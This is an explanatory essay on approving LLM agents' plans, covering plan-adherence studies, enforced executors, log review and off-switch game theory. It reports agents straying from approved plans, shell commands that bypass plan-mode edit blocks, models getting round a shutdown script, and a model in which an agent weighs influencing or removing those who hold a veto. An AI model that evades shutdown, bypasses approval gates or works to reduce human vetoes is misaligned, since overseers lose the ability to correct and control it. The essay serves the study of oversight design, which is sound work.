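Planning researchers have a standard notation, PDDL, in which each action has explicit preconditions and effects. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had a small language model plan 104 tasks on live websites, in both prose and PDDL. The same model then compared these plans with ones based on experts' notes. It found that 29% of the steps in the prose plans matched nothing in the expert plan, compared with 15% in the PDDL plans. The prose plans were also longer, averaging 5.5 steps to PDDL's 4.4. PDDL did not prevent misunderstandings,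 including some that software can't find by checking preconditions. For example, where an expert plan specified Audis built between 1992 and 2015, both the prose and PDDL plans filtered for cars built before 2015 and left out the 1992 limit.

In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used formal checks during execution as well. Their software turns each tool's required inputs into preconditions and its outputs into effects. Suppose a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner produces five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. It records only that some city's coordinates are available, so a language model has to add lookups for the other city and the second date.

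The software accepts such additions only if the rest of the plan still works, meaning that the extra actions $\rho$ followed by the remaining plan $\pi$ must be a valid plan from the current state $s$. The test doesn't establish that an extra action is necessary, so a pointless second lookup of Paris would pass. A language model checks whether a call concerned the right city only after the call has been made. This is soon enough for a weather forecast, but a payment would already have gone through.

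In *RunAgent*, Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which the user writes steps in prose but marks conditions, jumps and repetitions with the keywords IF, GOTO and FORALL, which the software processes itself. They added FORALL because language models told to do something for every item in a set usually did it for only some. RunAgent checks each result against conditions that a language model derives from the task. If a step fails too often, the program accepts an answer straight from the language model so that it can finish the plan, although an approver would usually prefer it to stop.

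### How often agents keep to their plans

Most agents work in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next. Giving such an agent a plan adds text for it to read but leaves the loop unchanged. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared three conditions to test what difference a plan makes. In the first, the agent had no explicit plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop with the plan in view. In the third, it chose a type of plan and a matching executor carried it out, so the plan's structure controlled the order of work.

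They used three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Mind2Web and WebArena of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified of real software bugs. To see whether agents in the ordinary loop kept to their plans, a rule-based program matched each declared step to the actions the agent took. It counted a plan as kept only if every step that it could score occurred in the declared order. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as percentages of plans kept:

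| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| WebArena | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |

The 0% figures are based on few plans. Across all plan lengths, Qwen kept to 24–42% of its plans and Gemma to 12–61%, depending on the benchmark. Oota and colleagues give the range outside WebArena as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.

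Much of the fall with length occurs because each extra step is another chance to depart from the plan, even if the agent is no more careless with long plans. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its place, it would keep to 41% of four-step plans ($0.8^4$) and 9% of eleven-step plans ($0.8^{11}$), close to the Mind2Web figures. This makes no difference to the approver, since the one missing step may be the check before the deletion.

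For judging plan approval, the test is lenient because it allowed extra actions between the declared steps. An agent that deleted an unrelated folder halfway through could still count as having kept to its plan. The scores are also rough. On a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. If two people who read the same plan and actions often disagree about whether the agent kept to the plan, it can't be a very exact commitment.

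None of the three models is among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones may do better. The agents were also following plans they had written themselves, which no person had approved. Agents might follow a plan more closely if told that a person had approved it, but this experiment did not test that.

Evidence from everyday work is similar, though it concerns standing instructions rather than plans. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines 6,541 code changes by three widely used coding agents in projects that include instruction files for agents. On average, the agents followed 60% of the instructions whose effects the researchers could check. They always followed some instructions and never followed others, which suggests fixed habits more than occasional lapses.

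*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four older models and found that the models sometimes followed their own habits instead of the plan. The standard plan was to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. The score for order was the largest share of these phases that first occurred in the planned sequence. An agent that first did them at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10 would score three quarters, because three of the four (steps 1, 8 and 10) were in order. When the plan put fixing the bug before reproducing it, one model, Devstral-small, still reproduced it first. When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it. With no plan, each model followed a routine from its training.

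The plan can also lose influence as more text follows it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, compared a model's internal activity with and without the exchange in which it had written its plan. In an older Llama model, the difference at the second action after the plan was a quarter of its size at the first. In a Qwen model the difference grew, so the fading does not occur in every model. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four of their models.

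### How much a plan steers

A plan can strongly influence an agent that doesn't follow all of it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave customer-service agents tasks that required looking at two records, A and B, in either order. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record came first. On retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked at A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first and in 0.3% when it put B first. With no plan, it looked at A first in 85% of runs.

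The agent followed the plan: swapping the A-first plan for the B-first plan changed the result by 91 percentage points. Removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6 points, because the agent would probably have done what that plan specified anyway. Someone who ran only the removal test might therefore conclude that the agent ignored plans. In a separate set of retail tasks, reversing the list of records on the screen cut Luna's choice of A from 97% to zero when it had no plan, but the plans directed its choice as firmly as before.

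An approver's edit to a priority can therefore strongly affect what the agent does next. This is consistent with the low rates of plan-keeping, because Li and colleagues measured one early choice between two harmless lookups, while Oota and colleagues counted a plan as kept only if the agent followed every step in order. Steering did not clearly help with the task as a whole. In 1,080 complete runs, success with a plan ranged from 19 points below to 8 points above success without one, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks clearly differed from zero.

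### What would bind the executor

A model that followed plans more reliably would help, but an approver can't verify in advance that it will follow them. The alternative is to have software control execution according to the plan. In Oota and colleagues' third condition, software gives the model its steps in the planned order. They did not score these runs for order because the software guarantees it.

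Such an executor controls when a step starts but not everything that happens within it. In the earlier plan to compress an archive, copy it, check the copy and delete the originals, the model might look only at the copy's file name and report that the check succeeded. To enforce the check, the system must withhold the delete command until a separate program has compared the checksums. Plan modes block editing tools in the same way before approval, but this block applies to a single step after approval.

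The system also needs a rule for which departures from the plan require new approval. If every extra action required it, the approver would have to answer many requests to list a folder or retry a failed copy. Shrestha and colleagues' rule accepts an addition if the rest of the plan remains valid, which is precise but would permit too much on its own. For example, if the new disk is full, the agent may propose to delete last year's backups from it. The rule would allow this because the deletion makes room for the rest of the plan to work, but the owner of the backups might object. A safer rule would also name effects that always need approval if the plan didn't include them, such as deleting, spending money or sending data to outsiders. The limits that staff now send to Perseverance serve a similar purpose, since the rover may rearrange its day within them without further approval.

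Somebody has to check afterwards whether the agent stayed within the plan. The agent's own summary is poor evidence, because an agent that misread a step will probably misreport it too. Anthropic recommends logging the plan, its revisions and the name of the person who accepted it. The tools and the operating system can log what the agent did, but these logs may run to thousands of entries, and the important choice may be in only one of them.

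Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a way to search such records. A program that uses no language model splits the code or the log into pieces of evidence, each linked to its source. It groups them into behaviours, for instance a user's demand, the agent's action and its reply, and connects related behaviours in a graph. A language model then compares the graph with the task's written requirements and points out decisions that a person should check. A detailed approved plan could replace those requirements.

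In one test, Sun and colleagues made five hidden changes to each program without updating its documentation. One change replaced a rule requiring answers to match exactly with one requiring only similar meaning. The programs still passed their existing tests. All eight models were better at locating the evidence with the graph, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. In a harder test, the models read logs of real coding sessions and had to identify decisions that the user later complained about. None scored above 0.52. This kind of review can direct an approver's attention, but it would still miss many departures.

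### When the world differs from the plan

The main argument against binding an agent to its plan is that plans rest on guesses. A website may have moved its search box, or a bug may not be where it was reported. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 47% of tasks when it could treat its plan as advice, and 37% when the executor made it follow a fixed plan without revisions. But on ALFWorld, a fixed plan raised Gemma's success rate from 15% to 52%. In both cases, an executor that divided the task into subgoals did better than a fixed plan, with success rates of 54% for DeepSeek on WebArena and 60% for Gemma on ALFWorld.

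Liu and colleagues found cases where following the approved plan hindered the models. When told to reproduce a bug before fixing it, the models sometimes wrote a faulty test and then spent the rest of the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug, although some may have remembered the solution from their training data.

These results are evidence against continuing with a plan that has stopped working, but an executor bound to its plan doesn't have to continue. It can stop and submit a new plan, as Magentic-UI does. This delays the work, especially if the approver is asleep. Conditions written in advance, such as "if the new disk is full, use the spare one", reduce the number of stops, but only for problems that somebody foresaw.

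Letting the agent revise the plan by itself avoids the delay. In Aghzal and colleagues' experiments, one round of replanning substantially raised the success rate but also moved the formal plans further from the experts' plans. The model's plans lacked 2% of the experts' steps before replanning and 15% afterwards. Some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary on the real website, but an approver who had accepted the original plan because it included one of them would need to see the new plan to know that the step was gone.

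## Does the off-switch game describe plan approval?

An agent whose plan stops working can submit a new one or carry on. If no software forces it to submit the new plan, the approver depends on deference, the agent's choice to wait for a human decision when it could act at once. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small mathematical model of this choice. They found that a machine that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it alone, provided that it was unsure what people wanted and that people were good enough at deciding.

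### Three moves

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is. Both players receive the same payoff.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, for a payoff of $U$. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero. Or it can tell the human its planned action and wait. The human then either lets it act, for $U$, or switches it off, for zero.

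The waiting move is a simple form of plan approval. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes it as a proposal that the human approves or rejects, with rejection serving as the off switch. The robot corresponds to the planner, the human to the approver and the action to the plan. The earlier example of a plan that might save 10 hours or lose 50 showed what a review was worth to the person who needed the work done. In the game, the robot shares the human's payoff, so the same kind of calculation gives the robot a reason to ask.

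### Why a perfect approver is worth waiting for

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the approver accepts a plan worth $U$. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$ on average, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value according to the planner's beliefs. Without waiting, the planner's best choice is to act if $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is positive and to drop the plan if it is negative. The incentive to wait is the difference:

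$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Suppose the approver never errs, accepting every plan worth zero or more and vetoing the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is then never negative. To see why, split $U$ into a gain $U^+$, which equals $U$ when the plan is good and zero otherwise, and a loss $U^-$, which equals $-U$ when the plan is bad and zero otherwise. Then $U = U^+ - U^-$. A perfect approver blocks every loss and lets every gain through, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U^+]$. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U^+] - \mathbb{E}[U^-]$, which is less by $\mathbb{E}[U^-]$. Dropping the plan is worth zero, which is less than waiting by $\mathbb{E}[U^+]$. The incentive is the smaller of these two differences:

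$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U^+],\, \mathbb{E}[U^-]\} \ge 0$$

If the planner thinks the plan could turn out good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly the best move.

If a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting at once yields $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. With a perfect approver, waiting yields $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, because the veto turns the −20 into zero. The incentive to wait is therefore 4, the expected loss that the veto removes. If the chance of a bad outcome were 0.4 instead, acting would yield −2, so a planner that could not wait would drop the plan and get zero. Waiting would yield 6, so the incentive to wait would also be 6. A planner gains most from asking when acting and dropping the plan have the same expected value.

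Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the argument holds even for a very confident planner. But the incentive to ask can become tiny. Neth gives the example of an assistant program, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she will like the hotel, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. In that case, asking is better only if it is almost no trouble for Rob and Alice, and Alice answers almost perfectly.

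### How good the approver has to be

Real approvers make two kinds of mistake, letting bad plans through and vetoing good ones. Let $c$ be the catch rate, the share of bad plans that the approver stops, and $g$ the share of good plans that the approver passes. For the plan worth +10 or −20, waiting now yields

$$0.8 \times 10g - 0.2 \times 20(1-c) = 8g - 4(1-c)$$

Acting at once still yields 4. Subtracting it leaves $4c - 8(1-g)$. If asking costs $k$, waiting pays only if

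$$4c > 8(1-g) + k$$

The left side is the loss the approver prevents, and the first term on the right is the gain lost to mistaken vetoes. If asking itself causes no loss, the catch rate must be more than twice the rate of mistaken vetoes.

| Approver | Bad plans caught | Good plans passed | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| Careful | 90% | 95% | 7.2 | 3.2 |
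| Hasty | 50% | 75% | 4 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 | −2 |
| Vetoes everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | −4 |

The hasty approver stops half the bad plans, yet is worth no more to this planner than someone who accepts everything unread. The coin-tosser illustrates a point made by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that a planner never gains by exposing itself to a veto unrelated to the plan's merits. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only the pending action caught 45% of the forbidden requests and passed 92% of the harmless ones. An approver with those rates would give this planner an incentive of just over 1.

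The accuracy an approver needs also depends on the planner. Suppose the planner improves until 98% of its plans are good, with good plans still worth +10 and bad ones −20. The approver can now save at most $0.02 \times 20 = 0.4$ per plan, while mistaken vetoes could lose up to $0.98 \times 10 = 9.8$. An approver who catches 90% of bad plans is worth consulting only if they wrongly veto less than 3.7% of good ones. The careful approver in the table, who vetoes 5% of good plans, was well worth consulting before the planner improved but no longer is.

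Neth used the second hotel example to argue against the original theorem. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. People might well give a wrong answer that often, because they misread a question, change their minds or deceive themselves about what they want. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident planner will stop asking. The planner therefore tends to defer but is not guaranteed to, and the strength of that tendency depends on its confidence in its own judgment and in its approver's answers.

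The analysis also holds when the plan has more than two possible values. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the robot any beliefs about $U$ and the human any pattern of mistakes. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. In the example these are 0.8, 10, −20, $g$ and $c$. Wängberg and colleagues also treat a mistaken human as a rational player with the opposite payoffs. In those cases the game becomes a contest, because the human seems to the robot to be working against the human's own interests. A planner that overrules its approver may therefore believe it is acting for the approver's good.

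### Listening to a veto and obeying it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth objects that waiting for a veto differs from gathering information, because the veto is binding. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time. Booking the hotel at once is worth 40 to Rob. Asking Alice and then deciding for itself is also worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said, but asking her and doing what she says is worth slightly less.

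The running example has the same structure. After a veto, the planner can re-estimate its plan's value. The good plans that the approver vetoes contribute $8(1-g)$ to the average and the bad ones contribute $-4c$. The plan therefore looks worse than doing nothing exactly when $4c > 8(1-g)$, which is also the condition for free asking to be worthwhile. In this model, a planner has reason to submit to a veto only if the veto would convince it that its plan is worse than doing nothing.

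That is weak protection if the planner's beliefs are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to avoid writing down human preferences correctly, which nobody knows how to do. But once approvers can err, the planner's choice depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and Neth argues that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. A planner with a strange prior may dismiss a sensible veto as a slip. Neth also questions whether advanced systems would reason as the theorem requires. A system that gives extra weight to worst cases may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. Computing exact probabilities is also often impractical, so a realistic system should expect to make mistakes when updating its beliefs.

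### An approver who errs on close calls

In the table, an approver is as likely to miss a disaster as a minor fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people seldom go wrong when much is at stake. The probability of acceptance rises smoothly with the plan's value:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how noisy the approver is. Near zero, the approver is almost perfect, and as $\beta$ grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. If the planner's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive to wait is

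$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of the acceptance curve, and $C$ is the event that the approver overrules the planner's best guess. If $\mu$ is positive, the planner would have acted, so $C$ is a veto.

The second term is what the planner would expect to lose if corrections were random. It is the chance of a correction times the average value of the choice the planner would have made. The first term is what the planner expects to gain because corrections are not random. It grows with the planner's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, and with the average slope, which measures how strongly the approver's decision responds to the plan's value. The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. When $\mu$ is positive, subtracting the value of acting at once,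 $\mu$, leaves the two terms above.

The plan worth +10 or −20 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. For a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation, the formula gives these values:

| Noise $\beta$ | Chance of accepting a plan worth −20 | Chance of vetoing a plan worth +10 | First term | Second term | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0% | 0% | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
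| 10 | 12% | 27% | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 27% | 38% | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |

The noisiest of these approvers still stops nearly three quarters of the plans worth −20, but the planner would do slightly better by ignoring that approver. If the planner is certain of the plan's value, $\sigma$ is zero, so the first term vanishes and the incentive can't be positive. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in a version where the human signals their preferences, if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

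A planner should sometimes act without waiting for approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge how well the car is doing it. Most approvers know far more than a toddler, but their mistakes may also extend beyond close calls. Deleting an archive before checking the copy could be one of the most damaging errors in a plan, and it is easy to miss because the steps look almost the same in either order. For such mistakes, the two rates $c$ and $g$ are a better guide than the smooth curve.

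Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the off-switch game in which the robot first receives a noisy hint about what the human wants. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Planners usually choose among a very large number of plans. A planner made as uncertain as possible about what its user wants would readily submit its plans for approval, but most of them would be poor.

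### A planner that is sure of its goal

A classical planner assigns no probability to its goal being wrong. It also assumes that actions never fail, and under that assumption any plan it finds will succeed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that is certain of its plan's value, $U$. If the plan is worth 10 and the approver passes 95% of such plans, waiting for approval yields 9.5 on average and acting immediately yields 10. In general, a planner that knows its plan is worth $u > 0$ loses $(1 - \pi(u))\,u$ by waiting, where $\pi(u)$ is the probability that the approver passes the plan. This loss is zero if the approver never errs, but waiting never produces a gain. So the argument for deference gives a fixed-goal planner no reason to wait for a perfect approver, and it gives the planner a reason not to wait for an imperfect one.

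Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, develops this negative side of the model. An agent that regards its goal as settled faces an expected loss for as long as a human can override it. This loss is $d = vL$, where $v$ is the probability of an override and $L$ is the average loss when one occurs. In the example just given, $v$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 10, so $d$ is 0.5, the half point that the planner loses by waiting. The loss arises whether the goal is to cure a disease or to tidy a disk, so a harmless goal doesn't by itself make an agent content to be overruled.

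Such an agent won't necessarily act against its approver, because resistance has drawbacks too. Clark compares possible responses, from accepting the veto to influencing or removing the people who hold it. A response's net benefit is the share of $d$ it is expected to recover, minus the loss from making the attempt and the expected loss from provoking an override. Suppose a way of making vetoes rarer would succeed half the time and recover 0.4, but trying it loses 0.05. If it also has a 10% chance of provoking an override that loses all 10, its net benefit is $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.05 - 0.1 \times (10 - 0.5) = -0.8$, and the agent does better to comply. If the chance of provoking an override is 1%, the net benefit is about +0.06. These figures are invented, and Clark doesn't claim to know the real ones, but they show that a settled agent's compliance can depend on how closely people are watching.

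Clark's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, as Clark acknowledges. The most important assumption is that the agent expects nothing useful from an override. But an agent that is sure of its goal may still expect to make mistakes in pursuing it, which gives it a reason to keep an approver who catches them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack a fact that the human has. For example, a planner for the archive could be certain that its owner wants the old disk cleared but uncertain whether copying ever fails. It would then have a reason to consult someone who has lost files before. Clark conjectures that training produces settled agents by default, but presents no proof and names researchers who expect the opposite.

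### Taking the choice away

Classical planners have nevertheless worked under human approval for decades without trouble of this kind. MAPGEN could not send a plan to Mars, because engineers translated each plan into commands only after the approval meeting. Its search did not include skipping the meeting as a possible action, and it had no model of the people who would attend. The off-switch game doesn't explain why such a planner waits, because an enforced gate like this one removes the option of acting at once, so the planner never faces the choice the game was meant to study.

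If we remove the planner's option to act without approval from the off-switch game, it can only submit its plan or drop it. A planner that is certain its plan is worth 10 will then submit it even to an approver who decides by tossing a coin, because an average of 5 is better than the zero it gets by dropping the plan. Designers have to make sure that no other route to execution exists, but they don't have to make the planner uncertain or persuade it that its approver is competent.

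*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) compares the two approaches in a game with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game, which includes the off-switch game as a special case.) The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in its reward function makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. The human can order it to shut down before the damage occurs, but the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the expected value would be −0.6.

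Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever it receives the order. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. The payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. The faulty robot is as confident as before, but its confidence no longer affects whether it shuts down. The designer has to get one small piece of software right, whereas voluntary deference requires getting the robot's whole model of human preferences right. Carey concludes that the theorems on deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

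The protection lasts only as long as the robot can't avoid the point where the button works. In another version of Carey's game, the faulty robot takes a detour past that point, and the average is negative again. Coding agents have similar detours, such as the shell commands that get around the block on edits in xAI's plan mode. An agent may use one of these commands because it is convenient, without intending to avoid approval, but the unapproved change is still written to disk.

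Enforcement can also make outcomes worse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when human orders are imperfect, a robot with a good model of what the person wants can achieve more than one that always obeys. In the running example, a gate with a coin-tossing approver yields 2, while an ungated planner would yield 4. But the planner judges that it knows better by using the same model that may be faulty. The paper also found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less often than it should, while one whose model contains irrelevant extras errs on the side of obedience. People who can't inspect a planner's model have no easy way to tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one, which is a good reason to keep the gate, despite the lost value, when a plan could do serious damage.

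Voluntary deference still matters where an approval gate is impractical. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves forced overrides out of its repeated version of the model to isolate what would lead an agent to ask on its own when intervention is too burdensome or infeasible. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends that model to planners with private knowledge about their own proposals. Some products also let a language model decide whether to consult the user, as when Magentic-UI's Orchestrator judges whether its plan still fits.

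These agents probably don't make anything like the game's calculation. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. The available evidence suggests that the wording of instructions has a large effect on whether models allow themselves to be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and went on solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over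 every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Thorstad considers this poor evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task was harmless, most of the models showed little resistance, and in a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind, clearer instructions ended the resistance in the three models they tested. Even if all of that is true, an approver still has reason to worry. The models had a task and an instruction that interfered with it, and they were not weighing the human's error rate against their own uncertainty. How often they obeyed depended on how firmly the instruction was phrased, whereas an enforced gate works regardless of the phrasing. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

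### One action and a kept promise

The game also reduces the plan to a single action, which the human can only allow or block by switching the robot off. Approvers of real plans can often edit them. If the approver in the running example could turn every bad plan into one worth 6 instead of vetoing it, waiting would yield $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$, and the incentive to wait would rise from 4 to 5.2. Leaving out edits therefore makes the game understate the case for asking. However, the game also assumes that the human knows $U$ exactly, which overstates the case, since the approver of a thirty-step plan has to work out its value by reading it.

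The human is also the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if other sources exist, a robot may prefer to disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself. An agent that is unsure whether anyone still uses the old archive could ask the owner, or it could search the company's email. The search might save the owner time, but it would leave the agent to decide whether the evidence justified deleting the files.

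Finally, the robot in the game does what it announced, "as promised". With a perfect approver it has no reason to do otherwise, because approval means that the action is good. But real agents, like those that Oota and colleagues tested, often depart from their plans. Suppose that the executor abandons half the plans it starts and that whatever it does instead is worth 4 on average, the same as an unreviewed plan. Acting at once still yields 4. Waiting for a perfect approver yields $0.8 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4) = 5.6$, so the incentive to wait falls from 4 to 1.6. An enforced gate before the first step would not recover the difference unless the executor also had to return for another decision before leaving the approved plan.

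## What changes when the planner knows things the approver does not?

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth. Few approvers know this about a plan, because its value often depends on things that only the planner has examined, such as the code in a script or the error log of a disk. The approver also knows things that the planner doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) changed the game so that each player sees only part of the situation. They found that the robot sometimes does best by acting without asking, even when it shares the human's payoff and the human reasons perfectly.

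### The file deletion game

In this version, the game starts with a random state $S$, which includes all the facts that affect the outcome. Each player observes something about $S$, then has the same moves as in the original game. Both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't. Asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules, the probabilities and the payoffs.

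In the main example, the approver wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The planner obtains a script from another program. The script is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the planner has checked which it is. Running the script has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

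| Approver's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Success is worth more on version 2.0 because that system is faster. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code does little harm when it fails on version 2.0.

Suppose the planner always waits and asks only whether it may run the script. An approver with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she agrees. The pair earns an average of $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$ over the four equally likely cases.

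Now suppose the planner runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The approver answers as before. Legacy code earns +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. She refuses modern code on the old system, for 0, and allows it on the new one, for +5. The average is $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, and no other pair of strategies has as high an average.

The whole gain comes from the case where the approver has version 1.0 and a legacy script would have worked. When the planner always asks, she refuses the script because she can't tell it from one that would crash her computer. A planner that runs legacy code without asking recovers those 3 points. It also causes the harmless failure on version 2.0, but she would have approved that script anyway.

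The planner here isn't overconfident, and the approver reasons correctly. But the result depends on the planner having the right payoffs. If legacy code on version 2.0 destroyed something worth 20, the same strategy would average $(3 - 20 + 0 + 5)/4 = -3$. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person wants, so the strategy that maximises it isn't always desirable.

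### Which side should decide

If the approver knows everything the planner has observed, the planner can always wait for her without loss, because she can make any decision at least as well as it can. The planner never needs to wait if it knows everything the approver has observed. Both results hold even if the better-informed player doesn't know the whole state. In the original game, the human is the better-informed player.

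Communication can create the same conditions. If the planner can report everything it has observed, the approver can take over the whole decision. If she can report everything she has observed, the planner can. In the file deletion game, one word is enough in either direction:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The planner always asks, without naming the code type | 1 |
| The planner must ask before running code, but may discard a script itself | 1.25 |
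| The planner runs legacy code unasked and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| The planner names the code type and always asks | 2 |
| The approver names her system and the planner decides | 2 |

In the arrangement worth 1.25, the planner discards legacy scripts and submits modern ones. This is the best it can do behind an enforced gate if it can't describe the code.

Naming the code type and naming the system have the same payoff, so the model gives a designer no reason to prefer either. But a designer who doubts that the planner has the payoffs right has a reason to prefer naming the code type, because an approver who knows that the script is legacy code can refuse to run it on version 2.0, even if the planner believes it is harmless.

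### When more information means less asking

It would be natural to expect a planner to ask more often as its approver learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less. In a variant of their game, the approver's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B, all equally likely:

| Approver's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
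| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the approver sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, running the code is worse on average than not running it, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The planner does best by always asking, and the pair earns 1.

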